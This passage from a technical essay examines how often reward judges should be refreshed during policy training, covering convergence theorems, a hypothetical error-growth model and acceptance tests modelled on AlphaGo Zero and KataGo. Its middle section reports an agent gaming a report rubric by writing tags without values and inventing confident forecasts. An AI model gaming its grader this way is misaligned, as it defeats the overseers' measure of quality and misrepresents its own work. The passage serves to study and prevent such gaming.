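A fast judge keeps the penalty close to 3p, which outweighs the 2p, but with a slow judge the policy pads its answers long before the penalty catches up. The theorem doesn't apply to the last row, because a policy facing an almost fixed penalty never settles. Even if the policy did settle against a slow judge, it could settle on answers that exploit the judge's flaws.

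The fast judge in this example needs a correct threshold for excessive padding. In the ordinary runs of Sarr's toy experiment, the judge had no access to true quality, and updating it less often worked better. Faster updates apply corrections sooner, but they can also speed up the repetition of the judge's own mistakes.

#### What the theorems assume

Heusel and colleagues assume that small changes in either network produce only proportionately small changes in the updates. They note that networks with ReLU activations, which are common, fail this condition because the ReLU function has a sharp corner. A policy can also change sharply when the judge changes slightly, as discussed under performative stability.

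Borkar's original theorem requires each learner to have a unique resting point. Heusel and colleagues use a later result that allows local resting points, provided the learners start close enough to them. Without a unique resting point, Borkar can show only that the slow learner approaches a set of possible long-run motions, which may include endless cycles. Two judges that take turns overrating long and short answers could therefore alternate forever.

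The theorems also require that step sizes shrink over an endless run and that both learners stay within bounds, which has to be proved separately. A language-model run may end before any separation of speeds takes effect. A developer also can't create the right separation just by choosing two learning rates. Heusel and colleagues warn that the same learning rate can disturb the two networks by different amounts, and that a generator with the larger rate may still disturb the discriminator very little.

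The most important condition for convergence is that the noise averages out to zero. If labellers sometimes choose the worse answer at random, more labels can reduce the effect, but they can't correct a judge that always favours padding. The judge and policy may still converge, with the policy producing padded answers and the judge scoring them highly. A GAN's discriminator regularly receives an outside signal, because every batch includes new real images. Without such a signal, a self-trained judge could meet every condition for convergence and still have a poor standard of quality.

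### How long a growing error can wait

An invented model makes the tension between exploitation and correction explicit. Suppose the judge's error on the policy's current answers grows by 25% per round, and each refresh with outside labels removes half of it. With n rounds between refreshes, each cycle multiplies the error by:

1.25^n × 0.5

In this hypothetical example, refreshing every three rounds multiplies the error by 0.98 per cycle, so it slowly shrinks. At four rounds, the multiplier is 1.22, and the error grows despite the refreshes. The error would hold steady at an interval of about 3.1 rounds.

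The table shows what an initial error of 1 becomes after 12 rounds, measured just after the last refresh. The other columns cover refreshes that remove none of the error or make it 10% worse, as biased self-labels might.

| Rounds between refreshes | Refresh removes half | Refresh removes nothing | Refresh adds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 14.6 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 14.6 | 25.8 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
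| 4 | 1.82 | 14.6 | 19.4 |
| Never | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

If a refresh removes none of the error, every refresh interval fails equally. If it adds error, refreshing often is the worst choice and freezing the judge is the best. Whether a schedule helps or harms therefore depends on the labels. A refresh that removes some error, but less than 20%, can't offset one round's growth, so the error rises even with a refresh every round.

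In this model, refreshes are free, so when they help, the shortest interval is always best. In practice, refreshes need labels, which cost money. Suppose a full batch of labels removes half the error, but half a batch removes only a quarter. Over four rounds, one refresh with a full batch multiplies the error by 1.22, while two refreshes with half a batch each multiply it by 1.37. The longer interval is therefore better for the same number of labels, although the error grows under both schedules.

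The model also leaves out noise in the new judge and the time a policy needs to adapt to it. It treats the error as one number, but a real judge may stop overrating length and start overrating confidence. The error's growth rate would change with the policy's learning rate, and the error can't grow without limit on a bounded scale. Lowering the error doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. The model can therefore illustrate why a maximum safe interval may exist, but it can't identify the best interval.

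### What the judge learns from

The model gives some support to the rival view that the source of a judge's updates matters more than their timing. The small differences between intervals in EvoLM and the large benefit of continuous outside corrections in Sarr's experiment also suggest this.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, built a system around this idea. Its agent improves by collecting written instructions, called skills, while the language model underneath stays the same. Its grader is a combination of small checks, such as whether a database query lacks a necessary grouping command. The system searches for new combinations and ranks them by:

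(agreement with ten labelled examples) × (agreement with other checks on unlabelled outputs)^w − a penalty for size

The exponent w sets the weight of the second term. The ten examples, five clear failures and five good answers, anchor the grader to an outside standard. The system measures progress on a separate test set. It doesn't use this set to update the grader or the skills directly, but it does use it to decide when to undo changes to the skills.

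The grader's phases last 15, 8, 5 and 2 rounds and alternate with four 25-round phases for the skills. On coding tasks, the agent improved 106% as much as the same system did with the true answers, and on database queries, 110% as much. These differences are within the noise of three runs. On report writing, which has no true answers, it improved 88% as much as with an existing rubric.

#### Gaming that an outside judge caught

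The existing rubric for reports counted tags that were supposed to accompany figures, and in the first runs the agent learned to write a tag in place of the number. In the best-scoring rounds, about 30% of the tags had no value beside them. The agent also invented confident forecasts to satisfy a style rule. The rubric score rose by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a stronger language model outside the loop preferred the original reports in 88% of the pairs where it had a clear preference.

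Zhang and colleagues added a check for missing values and rewrote the feedback to the agent. The share of tags without values fell to about 1%, and the rubric score rose further. The outside judge still preferred the original reports. It had been penalising the tags themselves, which the reports were required to contain. Its verdicts changed considerably once its instructions explained the format.

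| Share of decided pairs won by the new reports | General instructions | Instructions explaining the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The audit found a real fault but greatly exaggerated its effect, since even the gamed reports roughly tied with the originals under the better instructions. The outside judge came from the same family as the agent's model, Claude, so the two may share some blind spots even though the judge was outside the training loop.

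To test the role of the ten examples, Zhang and colleagues disabled the safeguards that required candidate graders to give usable verdicts on them and to avoid giving every output the same verdict. In all three runs on report writing, the grader then accepted 94–100% of the agent's training attempts, compared with 75–83% with the safeguards in place. Removing the system for testing and retiring individual checks did not cause the same failure.

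This supports anchoring a judge to outside examples, although in this system the anchor made the grader more trustworthy without making the agent better. Agents trained with the useless graders scored about as well on the held-out tasks as those trained with the anchored ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that practice alone improved the skills. A policy whose weights are updated directly from the judge's scores would probably suffer more from a grader that accepts everything, because GRPO gets no training signal when all the scores are equal.

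The study doesn't compare refresh intervals, so it can't show that timing matters less. It does suggest that a developer should first find out whether an update makes the judge more accurate, because the best interval depends on the answer. Zhang and colleagues write that "the anchor cannot be manufactured", meaning that a search for better checks can apply the examples more widely but can't replace them.

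### Testing a new judge before using it

A developer can guard against a bad refresh by requiring each new judge to pass an acceptance test. A well-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing itself. Its single network both suggested moves and evaluated positions by estimating who would win. Every 1,000 training steps, a candidate network played 400 games against the best network so far, and it replaced that network in generating training games only if it won more than 55% of them.

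*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which drops the test. AlphaZero keeps one network, updates it continually and always uses the latest version. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. This shows that the test wasn't essential, but not that removing it helped, because AlphaZero also differed in its hardware and its treatment of symmetrical board positions, among other things.

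Other programs still tested new networks before adopting them. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes Leela Zero, a volunteer project that promoted new networks through matches against the current best until its training ended in February 2021. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which uses a lighter version of this test in which a candidate must win at least 100 of 200 games. Each KataGo candidate is a moving average of recent snapshots of the weights, so the program combines a form of soft averaging with hard replacement.

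The two thresholds differ more than they appear to. The table gives the chance of passing each test, assuming that games are independent and never end in a draw.

| Candidate's true win rate | AlphaGo Zero's test | KataGo's test |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |

AlphaGo Zero's rule almost never accepts a worse player, but it also rejects most small improvements. KataGo's rule accepts many candidates that are no better, but still rejects most that are clearly worse. If each refresh improves a judge only slightly, a rule as strict as AlphaGo Zero's could leave an outdated judge in place for a long time.

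AlphaZero succeeded without testing each new network before using it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that judges can be updated without a test. The rules of the game decide who won, so even a poor network produces games with correct results, and training on those results can repair it, whereas a poor judge produces wrong rewards.

A match between two judges can't show which is better, so the test needs outside labels. Suppose the old judge agrees with people on 75% of comparisons and the new one on 80%. On 100 comparisons, the new judge might be right and the old one wrong on 10, with the reverse on 5. Chance typically moves that five-comparison lead by about four, so the result is weak evidence. With 400 comparisons, the expected lead is 20 and the typical variation is about eight, which is much stronger evidence. Testing the new judge against the old one's verdicts would require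 no labels, but it would favour a judge that repeats the old one's mistakes.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) sets out a fuller procedure for safety judges that output probabilities. After an update, developers repeat the checks on a fixed set of examples, then the training runs with the new version. They also check the confidence threshold below which another model can take over the verdict, and change the threshold only if it no longer meets the original rule. The training runs matter because a fixed set of examples can miss exploitable flaws, as it did with *Cooper*'s frozen judge.

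The Go programs don't show what to do when a new judge fails. AlphaGo Zero could keep using its best player because that player's games still had correct results. But if a developer keeps training against the old judge, the policy gets another interval to exploit it. In the invented error model, missing one refresh on a three-round schedule leaves the error 1.9 times as large after the next successful refresh. A developer whose new judge fails may therefore need to pause training until a better judge is ready.
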